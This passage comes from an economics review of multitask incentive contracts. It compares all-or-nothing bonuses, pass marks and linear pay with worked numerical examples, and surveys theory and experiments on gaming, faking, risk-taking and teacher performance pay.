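| Complements | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | £2.33 | £3.50 |
| Substitutes | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | £3.50 | £7.00 |

A single agent is cheaper in both cases. With substitutes, the required bonus is £5 whether there are one or two agents, but with two the principal has to pay it twice. With complements, a single agent needs a larger bonus than each specialist (£3.33 against £2.50), but this is still less than the two specialists' bonuses combined. Two specialists may also both shirk, because the £2.50 bonus is too small to make working worthwhile for an agent who expects the other to shirk.

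Balmaceda reports one exception to the rule that a single agent is better. If tasks are complements, no contract can make a single agent work on some tasks and neglect the rest. In the example, the agent would need at least £5 to work on only one task, but any bonus above £3.33 makes the agent work on both. A principal with two agents can pay only one of them. Balmaceda concludes that specialisation is better when success is worth too little to justify effort on every task.

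That freedom is worthless in the example. Hiring a specialist to work on one task costs £1.50, and the principal prefers this to no effort only if success is worth at least £7.50. At that value, the principal keeps £2.92 if one agent works on both tasks, compared with 75p using the specialist. The exception matters only where partial effort is worth paying for, and complementarity makes that less likely.

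Other models that Balmaceda reviews provide stronger reasons to split a job. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, agents search for evidence for and against a decision, and success on one side cancels success on the other in the overall result. No reward based on that result can make one agent work harder on both sides, so the principal should hire two. Ratto and Schnedler studied a principal who cares how the agent reaches a given output, when a single agent would take the easiest route and neglect the harder task. Zhang found that specialisation is always better when tasks are not complements, the agent is risk-averse and some tasks are harder to measure than others, because combining them makes the overall measure noisier. The case for a single job with a single bonus is therefore strongest when the tasks do not conflict, both have reasonably good measures and the agent does not mind risk.

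### Unequal tasks and visible effort

The calculations above use identical tasks, but Chen (2012), in *All-or-nothing payments*, found the same result in a general model where projects differ and are interdependent. It holds whether the principal sees no effort, can prove some of the effort in court, or can see it but not prove it.

A variation on the two-task example shows why the principal should still link payments when effort on one task is visible. Suppose the principal can now prove whether the agent worked on task 1. The principal could pay £1 for that work and a separate £2.50 bonus for success on task 2, at an average total cost of £3.00. It is better to pay £2.50 for success on task 2 only if the agent also worked on task 1. This costs £2.00 on average, which equals the agent's total cost of effort and leaves no rent. The agent works on task 1 without separate pay because neglecting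 it would forfeit the bonus for task 2.

Economists have disagreed about effort that the principal can see but cannot prove. Zhao (2008), in *All-or-Nothing Monitoring*, argued that the principal may do best to pay for output alone, even when it can monitor every task but one perfectly. In a comment on the paper, Chen (2010) replied that the way Zhao's contract uses such observations can be seen as restricting the schemes available to the principal, and proposed other ways to analyse the problem. The dispute does not affect the use of provable effort, but it suggests that results of this kind can depend on which contracts a model allows.

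### Pass marks over many tasks

A principal with many tasks will often want a pass mark below a perfect score. Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, studied models that suit this situation, including the case of a firm whose manager oversees several projects. Their agent is risk-neutral and has no preference between tasks, and the cost of effort rises in proportion to the amount. The tasks may be complements or substitutes. According to Balmaceda, they extended Laux's model by letting the agent choose any level of effort on each task, by capping pay, and by requiring that pay never fall as results improve.

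Bond and Gomes found that the agent's payoff is first convex and then concave in effort, so each extra unit of effort is worth more than the last up to some point and less after it. The payoff has this shape when the pass mark is three successes out of four and each task again succeeds with probability 0.8 with effort and 0.4 without.

| Tasks the agent works on | Chance of at least three successes | Gain from the last task |
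|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.179 | – |
| 1 | 0.294 | 0.115 |
| 2 | 0.461 | 0.166 |
| 3 | 0.666 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.819 | 0.154 |

Working on only one task achieves little, because the agent will probably still miss the pass mark. Adding work on a third task makes the most difference. By the fourth, the agent can already fail one task and still reach the pass mark, so extra work matters less.

If each task costs the agent £1, the agent works on all four when the bonus is at least £6.51. The agent works on three if the bonus is £6.30 and on none if it is £6.10. No bonus makes the agent work on exactly one or two tasks, because the agent would gain more by working on either more tasks or none.

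The middle case resembles what Bond and Gomes call excessive concentration, an inefficiency in how the agent divides effort among tasks. If the principal cannot pay more than £6.30, no contract gets effort on all four tasks in this example. With the pass mark of three, the agent works on three tasks, and the fourth can succeed only by chance. Balmaceda summarises the consequence in Bond and Gomes's model as insufficient total effort, the opposite of the overload that Laux found. Bond and Gomes also mention insufficient risk-taking.

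They also conclude that the best schemes in their model are generally fragile, meaning that a small change in circumstances can make effort collapse. In the two-task example, suppose the tasks are unrelated and the cost of one rises from £1 to £1.05 after the principal has set the pay.

| | Separate bonuses of £2.50 | All-or-nothing bonus of £4.17 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's effort before the rise | both tasks | both tasks |
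| The agent's effort after the rise | the cheaper task only | neither task |
| Chance of two successes after the rise | 32% | 16% |

Under separate bonuses, the task that has become more expensive is no longer worth the agent's effort, but the other is unaffected. Under all-or-nothing pay, the agent was indifferent between working on both tasks and working on neither, so an extra 5p of cost leads it to work on neither. Working on only the cheaper task would be even worse for the agent, leaving it 33p better off than not taking the job, compared with 67p from neglecting both.

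This fragility comes partly from assuming that the principal pays the bare minimum. Raising the all-or-nothing bonus to £4.38 would protect against a 10% increase in one task's cost and raise average pay to only £2.80. A principal willing to spend the same £4.00 as under separate bonuses could offer £6.25, and the agent would then keep working on both tasks until the cost of one doubled. But the principal has to know roughly how large a margin to leave, and one who guesses too low loses effort on every task at once.

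### Index thresholds in long relationships

Many employers use a balanced scorecard, which combines several measures of performance into one weighted score. In *Balanced Scorecards*, Kvaløy and Olsen (2021) ask when it is best to pay a bonus if this score exceeds a hurdle, or index threshold. Their answer depends on whether a court could enforce the contract. A court cannot check measures such as a supervisor's opinion of someone's teamwork, so the agent has to trust the principal to pay. Economists call this a relational contract. Kvaløy and Olsen show that, under common assumptions including normally distributed measurements, the best relational contract pays a bonus if the score exceeds a hurdle.

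The principal pays a promised bonus only if the continuing relationship is worth more to it than the bonus. This caps the pay it can credibly promise. As with a single measure, the cap favours a fixed prize for performance above a threshold.

If the hurdle equals the score the principal expects and each unit of effort on a task raises its average result by one unit, the incentive on task *i* is

$$\frac{B\,w_i}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

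Here *B* is the bonus, *w*ᵢ is the task's weight in the index and σ is the index's standard deviation. A noisier index therefore weakens the incentive on every task, even if the noise comes from only one of them.

Suppose two tasks are equally valuable, the bonus is £100, and the measurement errors are independent, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. With equal weights, an extra unit of effort on either task earns the agent about £12.60 on average. If the principal halves the weight on the noisier task, that rises to £22.10 for the precise task and falls only to £11.10 for the noisy one. The total incentive is much stronger, but the agent now has a reason to favour the precise task. The published version of *Balanced Scorecards* (2023) describes the best weights as this kind of trade-off between distortion and precision.

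Correlated errors can help for the same reason. If a high reading on one task tends to come with a low reading on the other, the errors partly cancel in the sum. With a correlation of −0.5 and equal weights, the £12.60 in the example rises to £15.10. An earlier version of *Balanced scorecards* (2020) notes that correlation can be beneficial and that the principal may also want to include measures a court could verify, because they make the index more precise.

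If a court can verify every measure, however, an explicit contract based on a well-designed scorecard can align the interests of owners and employees perfectly, as Budde (2007) showed in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*. The threshold in Kvaløy and Olsen's model comes from the difficulty of enforcing promises, while the one in Laux's model comes from the pay floor.

With several agents, clearing the hurdle is no longer enough to earn the bonus. In *Relational incentive contracts for teams of multitasking agents* (2023), each agent has an index, and the bonus goes to the best-performing agent, provided that agent's index exceeds the hurdle. The index usually also compares the agent with the others.

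Kvaløy and Olsen's work supports paying nothing below some overall level of performance, but not requiring success on every task. If one failure ruins the whole job, the principal would need a different kind of index or a separate minimum for each task.

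## Theory of the weak points: measurement error, gaming and unknown actions

In the two-task example, the principal recorded every result correctly and knew everything the agent could do. Real principals often have neither advantage. In a Nobel lecture, Holmstrom (2018) recalls a company planning project whose data he came to distrust for both technical and strategic reasons. The technical problem is measurement error, an unintended difference between the recorded result and the true one. The strategic problem is gaming, which means raising the recorded result without producing what the principal wants. Under threshold pay, a larger bonus can make up for measurement error, but it also makes gaming more tempting.

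### Random error

In the example, each task succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent works on it and 0.4 otherwise. Effort costs the agent £1 per task, and the principal pays either £2.50 for each success or £4.17 only if both tasks succeed. If an inspector passes 20% of failed tasks by mistake, a task passes with probability 0.84 if the agent works on it and 0.52 otherwise. Effort then raises the chance of passing by 0.32 instead of 0.4, so both schemes need larger bonuses.

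| Type of error | Average pay, separate bonuses | Average pay, all-or-nothing | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £4.00 | £2.67 | 33% |
| Inspector passes 20% of failed tasks, each independently | £5.25 | £3.24 | 38% |
| Inspector passes both tasks unseen 20% of the time | £5.25 | £3.71 | 29% |
| Inspector fails 20% of successful tasks, each independently | £4.00 | £2.67 | 33% |

All-or-nothing pay costs less than separate bonuses in every row, and mistaken passes increase its relative advantage if they are independent across tasks. With separate bonuses the principal pays for every mistaken pass, whereas all-or-nothing pay rewards one only if the other task also passes. This protection is weaker when the inspector mistakenly passes both tasks on the same occasions, because the second pass then adds less evidence of effort.

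Wrongly failed work costs the principal nothing extra on average. In the last row, the all-or-nothing bonus has to rise to £6.51, but a hard-working agent earns it 41% of the time instead of 64%, which cancels out the increase. This holds only if the agent doesn't mind risk and the principal knows about the error and can pay the larger bonus. If the bonuses are at their bare minimum and the principal overlooks even a 5% rate of wrongful failure, the agent does no work under either scheme.

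Wrongful failures do more harm when the list of tasks is long. If the inspector wrongly fails 5% of successful tasks, a flawless agent passes all ten tasks on a list only 60% of the time. For that agent to pass 95% of the time, the error rate would have to be about 0.5% per task. In the earlier ten-task example, where hard work succeeds 80% of the time on each task, a 5% error rate raises the all-or-nothing bonus from £93 to about £156 and cuts a hard-working agent's chance of earning it from 11% to 6%.

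An obvious remedy is to lower the pass mark. If the agent needs only nine passes out of ten, a flawless agent earns the bonus 91% of the time despite the 5% error. But some agents will then neglect a task on purpose, as in the earlier example with a pass mark of three out of four.

### Faking a pass

Now suppose the inspector makes no mistakes with genuine work, but the agent can fake a pass for certain at a cost of *g* per task. The agent is willing to pay more for a fake than the £1 that honest effort costs, because honest effort fails one time in five and a fake never does.

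Under separate bonuses of £2.50, an agent gains £1 per task from honest work, after the cost of effort, and £2.50 − *g* from faking, where *g* is the cost of faking one task. Faking is worthwhile if *g* is below £1.50. Under an all-or-nothing bonus of £4.17, the agent gains 67p in total from honest work and £4.17 − 2*g* from faking both tasks, so faking is worthwhile if *g* is below £1.75. All-or-nothing pay is therefore somewhat more exposed to faking, and if *g* is between £1.50 and £1.75, only separate bonuses get honest work.

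The difference is much larger if the agent can wait for the results and then fake whatever went wrong.

| When the agent decides to fake | Most the agent would pay per fake, separate bonuses | Most the agent would pay per fake, all-or-nothing pay |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting work | £1.50 | £1.75 |
| After seeing that exactly one task failed | £2.50 | £4.17 |

Under all-or-nothing pay, the last missing pass is worth the entire bonus, which also weakens the agent's incentive to work. If a fake costs £3, the agent's best plan is to work on neither task and, if one happens to succeed, fake a pass on the other. This gains the agent £1.23 on average, compared with £1.04 from working on both tasks and faking a pass if exactly one fails. Under separate bonuses, a £3 fake is never worth buying, so the agent works honestly.

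Raising the bonus makes the problem worse. The previous section suggested an all-or-nothing bonus of £6.25 to protect against a rise in the agent's costs. At that bonus, an agent who decides in advance will fake if *g* is below £2.13, instead of £1.75 at the smaller bonus. The principal has to choose between a small bonus, which may not sustain effort if costs rise, and a large one, which makes faking worthwhile in more cases.

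Better checking reduces faking under both schemes. If the principal catches one fake in five and counts it as a failure, a fake is no more likely than honest work to count as a success. An agent who decides in advance whether to fake will then do so only if faking costs less than £1, under either scheme. To deter cheaper fakes, the principal must catch a larger share of them, because the pay floor allows the principal to withhold the bonus but not to impose a fine.

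### Agents who watch the results come in

Under all-or-nothing pay, an agent who sees each result stops at the first failure. With ten tasks and a bonus large enough to make the agent start, the agent works on only 4.5 of them on average. The principal's loss depends on the value of partial success. If the job is worthless unless all ten tasks succeed, stopping early avoids wasted effort. But a maintenance company still wants a log of a failed repair, because the next technician needs to know what the first one tried.

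If the pass mark is lower, an agent may also relax after a good start. Take the earlier scheme with four tasks, a pass mark of three and a bonus of £6.51, which is just enough to make the agent work on all four without seeing any results. An agent who can see the results behaves differently:

- After two successes, the agent skips the third task and works on the fourth only if the third fails.
- After failing the first task, the agent skips the second and resumes work only if it succeeds by luck.

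On average, this agent works on 2.6 tasks instead of four, and the chance of reaching the pass mark falls from 82% to 72%. Separate bonuses of £2.50 don't have this problem, because each task is worth the same whatever has happened on the others.

In *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987) based their defence of linear pay on this kind of behaviour. Their agent controls the average rate at which several accounts grow, such as revenues and costs, while frequent small shocks move them up and down. The agent has constant absolute risk aversion, so their dislike of a given gamble doesn't depend on their wealth. The best contract is linear in the accounts, or in their total if the principal can see only that. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this partly to the agent's many possible strategies, which let the agent undermine and exploit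 complicated nonlinear schemes.

The argument is not conclusive when there is a pay floor. In the four-task example, a bonus of £7.50 keeps the agent working until passing or failing is certain. On average, the agent works on 3.3 tasks and earns £6.14, or £1.84 per task worked on, compared with £2.00 under separate bonuses. Gaming the pass mark therefore offsets only part of what the principal saves in rent.

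Linear pay can still be the best choice when pay has a floor, if the agent knows enough before choosing effort. *Robust contracting with additive noise* (Carroll and Meng, 2016) studies a risk-neutral agent with limited liability who sees a random shock to output before choosing effort. Under threshold pay, the agent can relax after a good shock and give up after a bad one. Linear pay gives the same incentive at every level of output, and the paper sets out what a model needs for this constant incentive to make linear pay optimal. *Tractability in Incentive Contracting* (Edmans and Gabaix, 2009) makes a related point about several periods. If the noise comes before the action in each period, the contract has to provide enough incentive in every situation, not just on average.

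### Agents who can gamble

An agent can also game a threshold by taking risks. In the earlier single-task example, the cheapest contract paid £10 for an output of £30 and nothing for £20 or less, and cost £4.00 on average.

Now suppose the agent sees the output before the principal does and can stake it on a fair gamble. With £20, the agent can take a gamble that yields £30 two times out of three and otherwise nothing, and so earns the £10 bonus two times out of three, or £6.67 on average. With £10, the chance of reaching £30 is one in three, so the agent earns £3.33 on average. The bonus contract is now equivalent to a one-third share of output.

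The principal could reduce the bonus to £9, which is now equivalent to a 30% share. Each contract costs £6 on average, and no contract is now cheaper. The possibility of gambling therefore costs the principal £2 and raises the agent's rent from £1 to £3.

Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2020) proved the general result in *Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent*. Their agent can add, at no cost, any noise that leaves average output unchanged. Wherever pay accelerates as output rises, as it does around a threshold, a risk-neutral agent gains by gambling between a lower and a higher output. The principal can do no better than to offer a contract that never makes gambling attractive. With a pay floor and a risk-neutral agent, a linear contract is optimal, and it is the only optimal contract if the principal is even slightly risk-averse. With a risk-averse agent, the optimal contract may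 give weaker incentives at high outputs, but it still never pays zero over a range of outputs and then a reward above that range.

Barron and colleagues show that moving output between periods works the same way. Suppose the agent steadily produces £20 a month, and the contract pays £10 for any month with an output of £30. Over three months, the agent can report £30, £30 and £0 and collect two bonuses instead of none. This averages £6.67 a month, the same as the gamble. The principal could prevent this by paying only for the total at the end, but many contracts apply the same terms every month or quarter.

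In the two-task example, gambling can eliminate the saving from all-or-nothing pay. If an agent with one success could stake it on an even chance of ending up with two or none, one success would be worth half as much as two, as under separate bonuses. The all-or-nothing bonus would have to rise to £5, and average pay would be £4.00 under both schemes. But few agents can gamble with a completed repair, so this weakness seems more serious for financial results and sales figures than for lists of distinct tasks.

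### When a bonus survives risk-taking

*Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers* (Palomino and Prat, 2002) reached a very different conclusion. A fund manager chooses both effort and the riskiness of a portfolio, and an investor who sees only the final return sets the manager's pay. The manager and investor are both risk-neutral, and pay cannot be negative or fall as the return rises. Under fairly general conditions, the best contracts include a fixed bonus for any return above a threshold.

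In one of their examples, a manager chooses among three portfolios. Returns are spread evenly between 4 and 6 for the low-risk portfolio, between 3.2 and 7.2 for the medium-risk one, and between 0 and 10 for the high-risk one. The medium-risk portfolio has the highest average return, 5.2 compared with 5 for the others. The manager picks whichever portfolio is most likely to exceed the threshold.

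| Bonus threshold | Chance with low risk | Chance with medium risk | Chance with high risk | Manager's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 90% | 75% | 58% | low risk |
| 5.2 | 40% | 50% | 48% | medium risk |
| 6.5 | 0% | 18% | 35% | high risk |

A threshold of 5.2 therefore leads the manager to choose the portfolio the investor wants. If a manager who makes no effort can buy only a safe asset with a return below the threshold, a bonus of twice the cost of effort is enough and leaves the manager no rent. A linear contract would also lead the manager to choose that portfolio, but with a pay floor it would leave the manager some rent.

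When a manager can shirk and also choose how much risk to take, the best bonus contract usually leaves the manager a rent and leads to the wrong amount of risk. Palomino and Prat showed which way the error goes when effort has only a small effect. If straying from the efficient risk level greatly reduces the average return, the investor sets a high threshold and the manager takes too much risk. If straying reduces the return only slightly, the investor sets a low threshold and the manager takes too little risk.

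The two models have different results because the agent can take different gambles in each. In Palomino and Prat's model, the manager chooses from a fixed range of portfolios, and the average return falls if the manager moves too far from the efficient one. In Barron and colleagues' model, the agent can design any fair gamble to fit the contract, without penalty. The timing of the gamble doesn't explain the difference, because Barron and colleagues still find linear pay optimal in a version where the agent gambles before seeing any output.

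Barron and colleagues also studied gambles that cost the agent more the more spread out their possible results are. The best pay then rises at an increasing rate with output, but not steeply enough to make gambling worthwhile. The case for a threshold therefore depends on how closely an agent can tailor a gamble to the threshold and how much that costs. A trader with access to complex derivatives can probably tailor gambles far more easily than a manager choosing among building projects.

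### Actions the principal does not know about

In all these models, the principal knows what the agent could do, even if it can't see what the agent does. Holmstrom and Milgrom saw this reliance on the principal's knowledge as a weakness of threshold pay. A much-discussed scheme by Mirrlees (1974) comes close to the ideal outcome with only two levels of pay. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) recall in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* that Holmstrom and Milgrom objected that the principal would need very precise knowledge of the agent's preferences, beliefs and technology, and that small departures from the assumptions could make the scheme perform quite badly. But they suspected that standard models could not fully capture the robustness of linear pay.

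*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) studies a principal who knows some of the agent's possible actions but doesn't know what others exist or how likely they are. The principal judges each contract by the lowest average profit it could produce, given that the agent always chooses the action that pays them best.

In the single-task example, the agent expects to gain £1 from the known actions under the £10 bonus. Suppose there is also an unforeseen action that costs the agent nothing, yields £30 slightly more than one time in ten and otherwise yields nothing. The agent would expect to gain slightly more than £1 from this action, so it would choose it. The principal would then keep only about £2 on average, instead of the expected £16.

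Under the 30% share, the agent expects to gain £3 from the known effort. Any unforeseen action they prefer must give them at least £3, so output must average at least £10, of which the principal keeps at least £7. This holds because the principal receives £7 for every £3 the agent receives, whatever the agent does.

Carroll proved that no contract offers a better guarantee than the best linear one. He starts from an arbitrary contract and finds its worst case. Any guarantee it provides comes from a linear inequality, under which the principal always gets at least a fixed amount plus a multiple of the agent's pay. Replacing the inequality with an equality gives a straight-line contract that pays the agent at least as much as the original for every output. The agent's known options therefore remain at least as attractive, and the principal's guarantee is at least as good.

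Planning for the worst case can be extremely cautious, though. In the single-task example, if an agent who is indifferent between actions chooses the one the principal prefers, the principal could guarantee itself £10 on average by paying nothing, because shirking yields that much and costs the agent nothing. No positive share guarantees as much. A principal who thinks unforeseen actions are merely possible would probably still want to pay for effort.

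### Unknown distributions with several tasks

*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* applies similar reasoning to uncertainty about the distribution of results. The principal knows the average result on each task for every choice of effort, but not how results vary around those averages or move together. The main theorem is that for any contract, some linear contract does at least as well in the worst case.

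In the two-task example, this would mean that the principal knows the success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 but not whether the two results are independent. An agent who works on both tasks might then succeed at both with a probability as low as 0.6, if the tasks never fail together. An agent who works on neither might succeed at both with a probability as high as 0.4, if the tasks always succeed or fail together. To guarantee effort, the principal would need an all-or-nothing bonus of £10, at an average cost of between £6 and £8. Separate bonuses of £2.50 would still cost £4.00 on average, because their average cost depends only on each task's chance of success.

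The proof generalises this observation. For any nonlinear contract, it constructs a possible distribution of results under which some linear contract leads to the same effort at the same average cost. If the true distribution is different, the linear contract performs the same, while the nonlinear one may do worse. A principal with good records could estimate how often tasks fail together, which would remove much of the uncertainty the theorem depends on.

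*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* also covers teams whose members are themselves unsure of the probabilities and plan for the worst case. If any member's pay is nonlinear, the only outcome robust in this sense is that nobody makes any effort.

### Why joint pay can be best for a team

Kambhampati (2024), in *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents*, also planned for the worst case but favoured nonlinear pay. In his model, several agents each do one task. The manager doesn't know all their possible actions but knows that they all have the same ones, that their results are independent and that none can affect another's success.

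In his main example, success on a task is worth £1 to the manager. Work always succeeds and costs the agent 25p. Suppose the manager pays each of two agents 50p if that agent succeeds. The most damaging unknown action costs the agent nothing and succeeds slightly more than half the time. Both agents choose it, and the manager keeps about 25p per agent on average.

Now suppose the manager pays each agent 50p only if both succeed. An agent whose colleague works, and therefore always succeeds, has the same incentive as before. The same unknown action is still the most damaging one, but if both agents choose it, they succeed together only about a quarter of the time. Average pay falls from 25p to 12.5p per agent, and the manager keeps 37.5p. In the worst case the agents work no harder than before, but the manager pays them less because each loses pay when the other shirks.

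With more than one unknown action, the agents can repeatedly undercut each other with slightly easier and less productive work. Kambhampati nevertheless proved that, for two agents who either succeed or fail, every contract with the best guarantee is nonlinear and pays each agent more when the other succeeds. His proof assumes that the manager must offer both agents the same terms and that, if several outcomes are possible, the agents settle on the one the manager prefers.

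The disagreement with Carroll therefore depends on what the principal can rule out. Kambhampati points out that linear pay is again favoured in Dai and Toikka's earlier model of teams, where one agent's action can affect another's productivity. His own result is hard to apply to one agent with several tasks, because the agent can link them, for example by using the same risky shortcut on more than one. It applies much better to separate workers who cannot influence each other.

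### Keeping the agent unsure which task counts

The principal can also respond to gaming by hiding part of the scheme. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that if civil service candidates didn't know which part of a subject the examiners would test, they would have to study all of it. Ederer and colleagues analysed when this reasoning holds for pay schemes.

In Ederer and colleagues' model, the agent has two tasks that compete for effort and privately knows which one is easier. The principal needs a reasonable balance between the tasks, but if she announces a linear scheme, the agent concentrates too much on the easier one. Ederer and colleagues show that no transparent linear scheme, even one chosen from a menu, can make agents work on both tasks whichever task they find easier. Instead, the principal can commit to choosing at random between two linear schemes, each of which gives more weight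 to a different task. The agent doesn't learn which scheme applies until the work is over.

Suppose an agent has ten hours and can produce one unit an hour on either task, but slightly prefers task 1. If the principal pays £1 per unit on both tasks, the agent spends all ten hours on task 1. Suppose instead that the principal tosses a coin to choose one task and pays £2 per unit on that task only. An agent who spends all ten hours on task 1 then gets either £20 or nothing, while one who divides the time equally is guaranteed £10. A sufficiently risk-averse agent will divide the time, but a risk-neutral agent has no reason to, since average pay is £10 either way.

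The cost of this kind of secrecy is clearest when measurements are noisy. Suppose each task's measurement error has variance σ² and the errors are independent. Paying £1 per unit on both tasks adds 2σ² to the variance of pay, while paying £2 on only one adds 4σ². A risk-averse agent wants compensation for the extra variance. If the errors always move together, both schemes add 4σ².

Ederer and colleagues find that the best random scheme beats every transparent linear one when the agent only slightly prefers one task, when the agent is very risk-averse and measurement error is small, or when measurement errors are either small or closely correlated. A transparent scheme is better if the principal already knows which task the agent prefers, if the agent isn't risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, or if the principal doesn't much need balanced effort across the tasks.

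Randomising can also help against unknown actions. Kambhampati's *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (2022) shows that in Carroll's model, a principal whose best linear contract gives the agent a positive share can do strictly better by randomising over several linear contracts. This holds only if the principal believes that randomising protects against what it doesn't know.

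Secrecy helps much less in the two-task example, where the agent is risk-neutral. If the principal paid £5 for success on one task chosen at random, each success would be worth £2.50 on average, the same as under separate bonuses. Average pay would again be £4.00, compared with £2.67 under all-or-nothing pay, although the principal would have to inspect only one task. Ederer and colleagues likewise note that randomisation would not reduce gaming under the assumptions of MacDonald and Marx, whose agent also either succeeds or fails at each task.

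## Evidence from people paid by threshold

In the models, paying by threshold is a cheap way to motivate effort, but an agent just below the threshold is tempted to fake the missing part, and an agent far below it is tempted to give up. Researchers have looked for these effects among students, teachers, salespeople and hospitals. Experiments allow a cleaner comparison of pay schemes than administrative records do, because the researcher assigns people to schemes. The records cover larger sums and longer periods, but often contain only what people chose to report.

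### False claims in word games

In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) tested whether a target leads people to lie about their results. In each of seven rounds, 154 undergraduates had one minute to form words from seven letters. The target was nine words a round, which matched the 90th percentile in an earlier trial. Afterwards the students checked their own work with a dictionary and reported anonymously whether they had made nine valid words in each round. Each student also played a last round with a unique set of letters, so the researchers could later match the reports to the actual words without knowing who the students were.

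One group received a flat $10 and were told to do their best. A second received the same $10 and a goal of nine words. The third received $2 for each round in which they reached nine words, and paid themselves from an envelope of cash.

| | Do your best | Unpaid target | Paid target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57 | 44 | 53 |
| Valid words per round | 5.46 | 5.83 | 6.17 |
| Rounds that reached nine words | 12% | 13% | 24% |
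| Rounds in which students claimed nine words | 14% | 18% | 33% |
| Students who made at least one false claim | 11% | 23% | 30% |
| False claims after exactly eight words | 4 of 27 | 10 of 29 | 16 of 33 |

Students with a target lied more often, mostly when they had only just missed it. Students in the target groups who sometimes lied had made an average of 7.5 words in the rounds they lied about and 5.0 in the rounds they honestly reported as misses. Counting errors do not explain this, because careless students would have understated their results about as often as they overstated them.

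Even with a paid target, 70% of students never made a false claim, although they had no reason to expect anyone to check. Only one student took money without claiming to have earned it, and the amount was one dollar. Students did not lie significantly more with the paid target than with the unpaid one, so part of the temptation to lie may come from wanting to reach a target for its own sake.

The effect on real output is less clear, because the differences in the average number of words were too small to be statistically reliable. Students with the paid target reached nine words in twice as many rounds as students told to do their best, which would fit extra effort near the threshold, but Schweitzer and colleagues report no test of that difference. They also point out that goals usually work by making people persist, and a one-minute limit leaves little time for that.

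The other two groups received a flat sum, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of a threshold from the effect of paying for results at all. In *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, Cadsby, Song and Tapon (2010) compared a threshold with other ways of paying for results, using a similar game and 158 Canadian undergraduates. One group earned $0.40 for every word. Another earned $3.60 for each round with at least nine words and nothing for rounds with fewer. A third group competed in a tournament that paid $3.60 for each round in which a student's result was at or above the 85th percentile of the session.

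The piece rate and the target pay the same for exactly nine words, but a student with eight could gain $3.60 from one false word under the target and only 40 cents under the piece rate. Either scheme could still produce more lying. In Cadsby and colleagues' model, people weigh the money against guilt, and a piece rate pays for every further false word, even for a student who already has nine.

Another student marked each workbook, and its owner could overrule the marks before reporting a total. This let the researchers distinguish a deliberate false claim from a marker's mistake that the owner accepted. The table counts only deliberate false claims.

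| | Piece rate | Target | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 52 | 56 | 50 |
| Correct words over seven rounds | 41.6 | 43.8 | 42.4 |
| Falsely claimed words per student | 1.3 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Students who made a false claim | 25% | 46% | 26% |

The target led to about three times as many overclaimed words as the piece rate, for practically the same output. A quarter of those words earned no money, perhaps because some students thought a claim of exactly nine would look suspicious. If only profitable lies are counted, the difference between the target and the piece rate just misses statistical significance at the usual level (*p* = 0.057). Large lies also occurred under the piece rate, where one student accounted for 38 of the 79 overclaimed words.

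The tournament also pays a fixed prize above a threshold, yet students in it lied no more than those on the piece rate. They could not know how many false words they would need to win, which resembles the secrecy about pay that Ederer and colleagues analysed. They may also have been reluctant to cheat because a false claim would take the prize from a fellow student rather than from the researchers.

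The target scheme cost much less than the piece rate. An average student on the piece rate earned about $16.60 for correct words. If students honestly reached nine words in about 15% of rounds, as in the trial that Cadsby and colleagues used to set the target, the target scheme would cost about $3.80 per student, and false claims would roughly double that. This is weak evidence in favour of thresholds because students may work about equally hard at a one-minute puzzle whatever they earn. Cadsby and colleagues also ran only one session for each scheme, so a chance difference between sessions could look like an effect of pay. They did not audit claims, and audits could have changed how much students lied under any of the schemes.

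### Many pass marks in Tanzanian schools

Teachers can vary their effort far more. In *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs*, Mbiti, Romero and Schipper (2023) report a two-year experiment in 180 Tanzanian primary schools. They randomly assigned 60 schools to bonuses based on pass marks, 60 to bonuses based on pupils' relative gains, and 60 to no bonuses. The bonuses covered reading and arithmetic in the first three grades and averaged about 3.5% of a teacher's annual net salary.

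Under the pass-mark scheme, called Levels, a teacher earned a separate bonus for each skill a pupil passed, so a pupil who could add but not multiply still earned the teacher some money. The organisers divided a fixed budget for each skill by the number of pupils who passed it, so harder skills paid more per pass. In the third grade, a pass was worth about $0.33 for addition and $1.74 for multiplication.

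The other scheme, Pay for Percentile, ranked each pupil against others with similar starting scores. The teacher's pay rose by the same amount for each step higher the pupil ranked. The experiment therefore compares a scheme that has many small thresholds with one that has none.

In theory, the ranking was the better scheme. In Mbiti and colleagues' simulations, it produced more total effort than Levels, which led teachers to concentrate on pupils in the middle and neglect the weakest and strongest. The actual results after two years were different.

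| Gain over schools without bonuses, in standard deviations | Levels | Pay for Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Test that determined the bonuses | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Research test with no bonuses attached | 0.095 | 0.041 (not significant) |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.22 would move a pupil from the 50th to the 59th percentile, and a gain of 0.095 would move the pupil to the 54th. Levels did at least as well as the ranking on both tests, although the difference was not significant on the research test. Levels was also cheaper to run, because it required only one test a year and no record of each pupil's earlier scores.

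The research test is probably the better guide to what pupils learned, since nobody's pay depended on it. The gain under the Levels scheme was less than half as large on that test as on the official one. Mbiti and colleagues attribute the gap to pupils trying harder on the official test. Cheating seems unlikely, because outside staff ran that test, photographed the pupils in advance and used ten versions of the paper. The ranking scheme had a similar gap, so thresholds do not seem to be the cause.

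Levels also raised attendance at the official test by 5 percentage points. The maths gain on that test could plausibly be anywhere from just below zero to 0.32, depending on how able those extra pupils were. The share of pupils repeating a year was 3.3 percentage points lower in Levels schools. This is some further support for real learning, because school committees decided who repeated from their own records.

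Direct evidence of effort is weaker. Teachers offered bonuses were absent as often as teachers in schools without them, and the evidence that they spent more time teaching was too imprecise to be conclusive. Teachers under both schemes expected almost twice the bonus they eventually received, so their response might weaken with experience.

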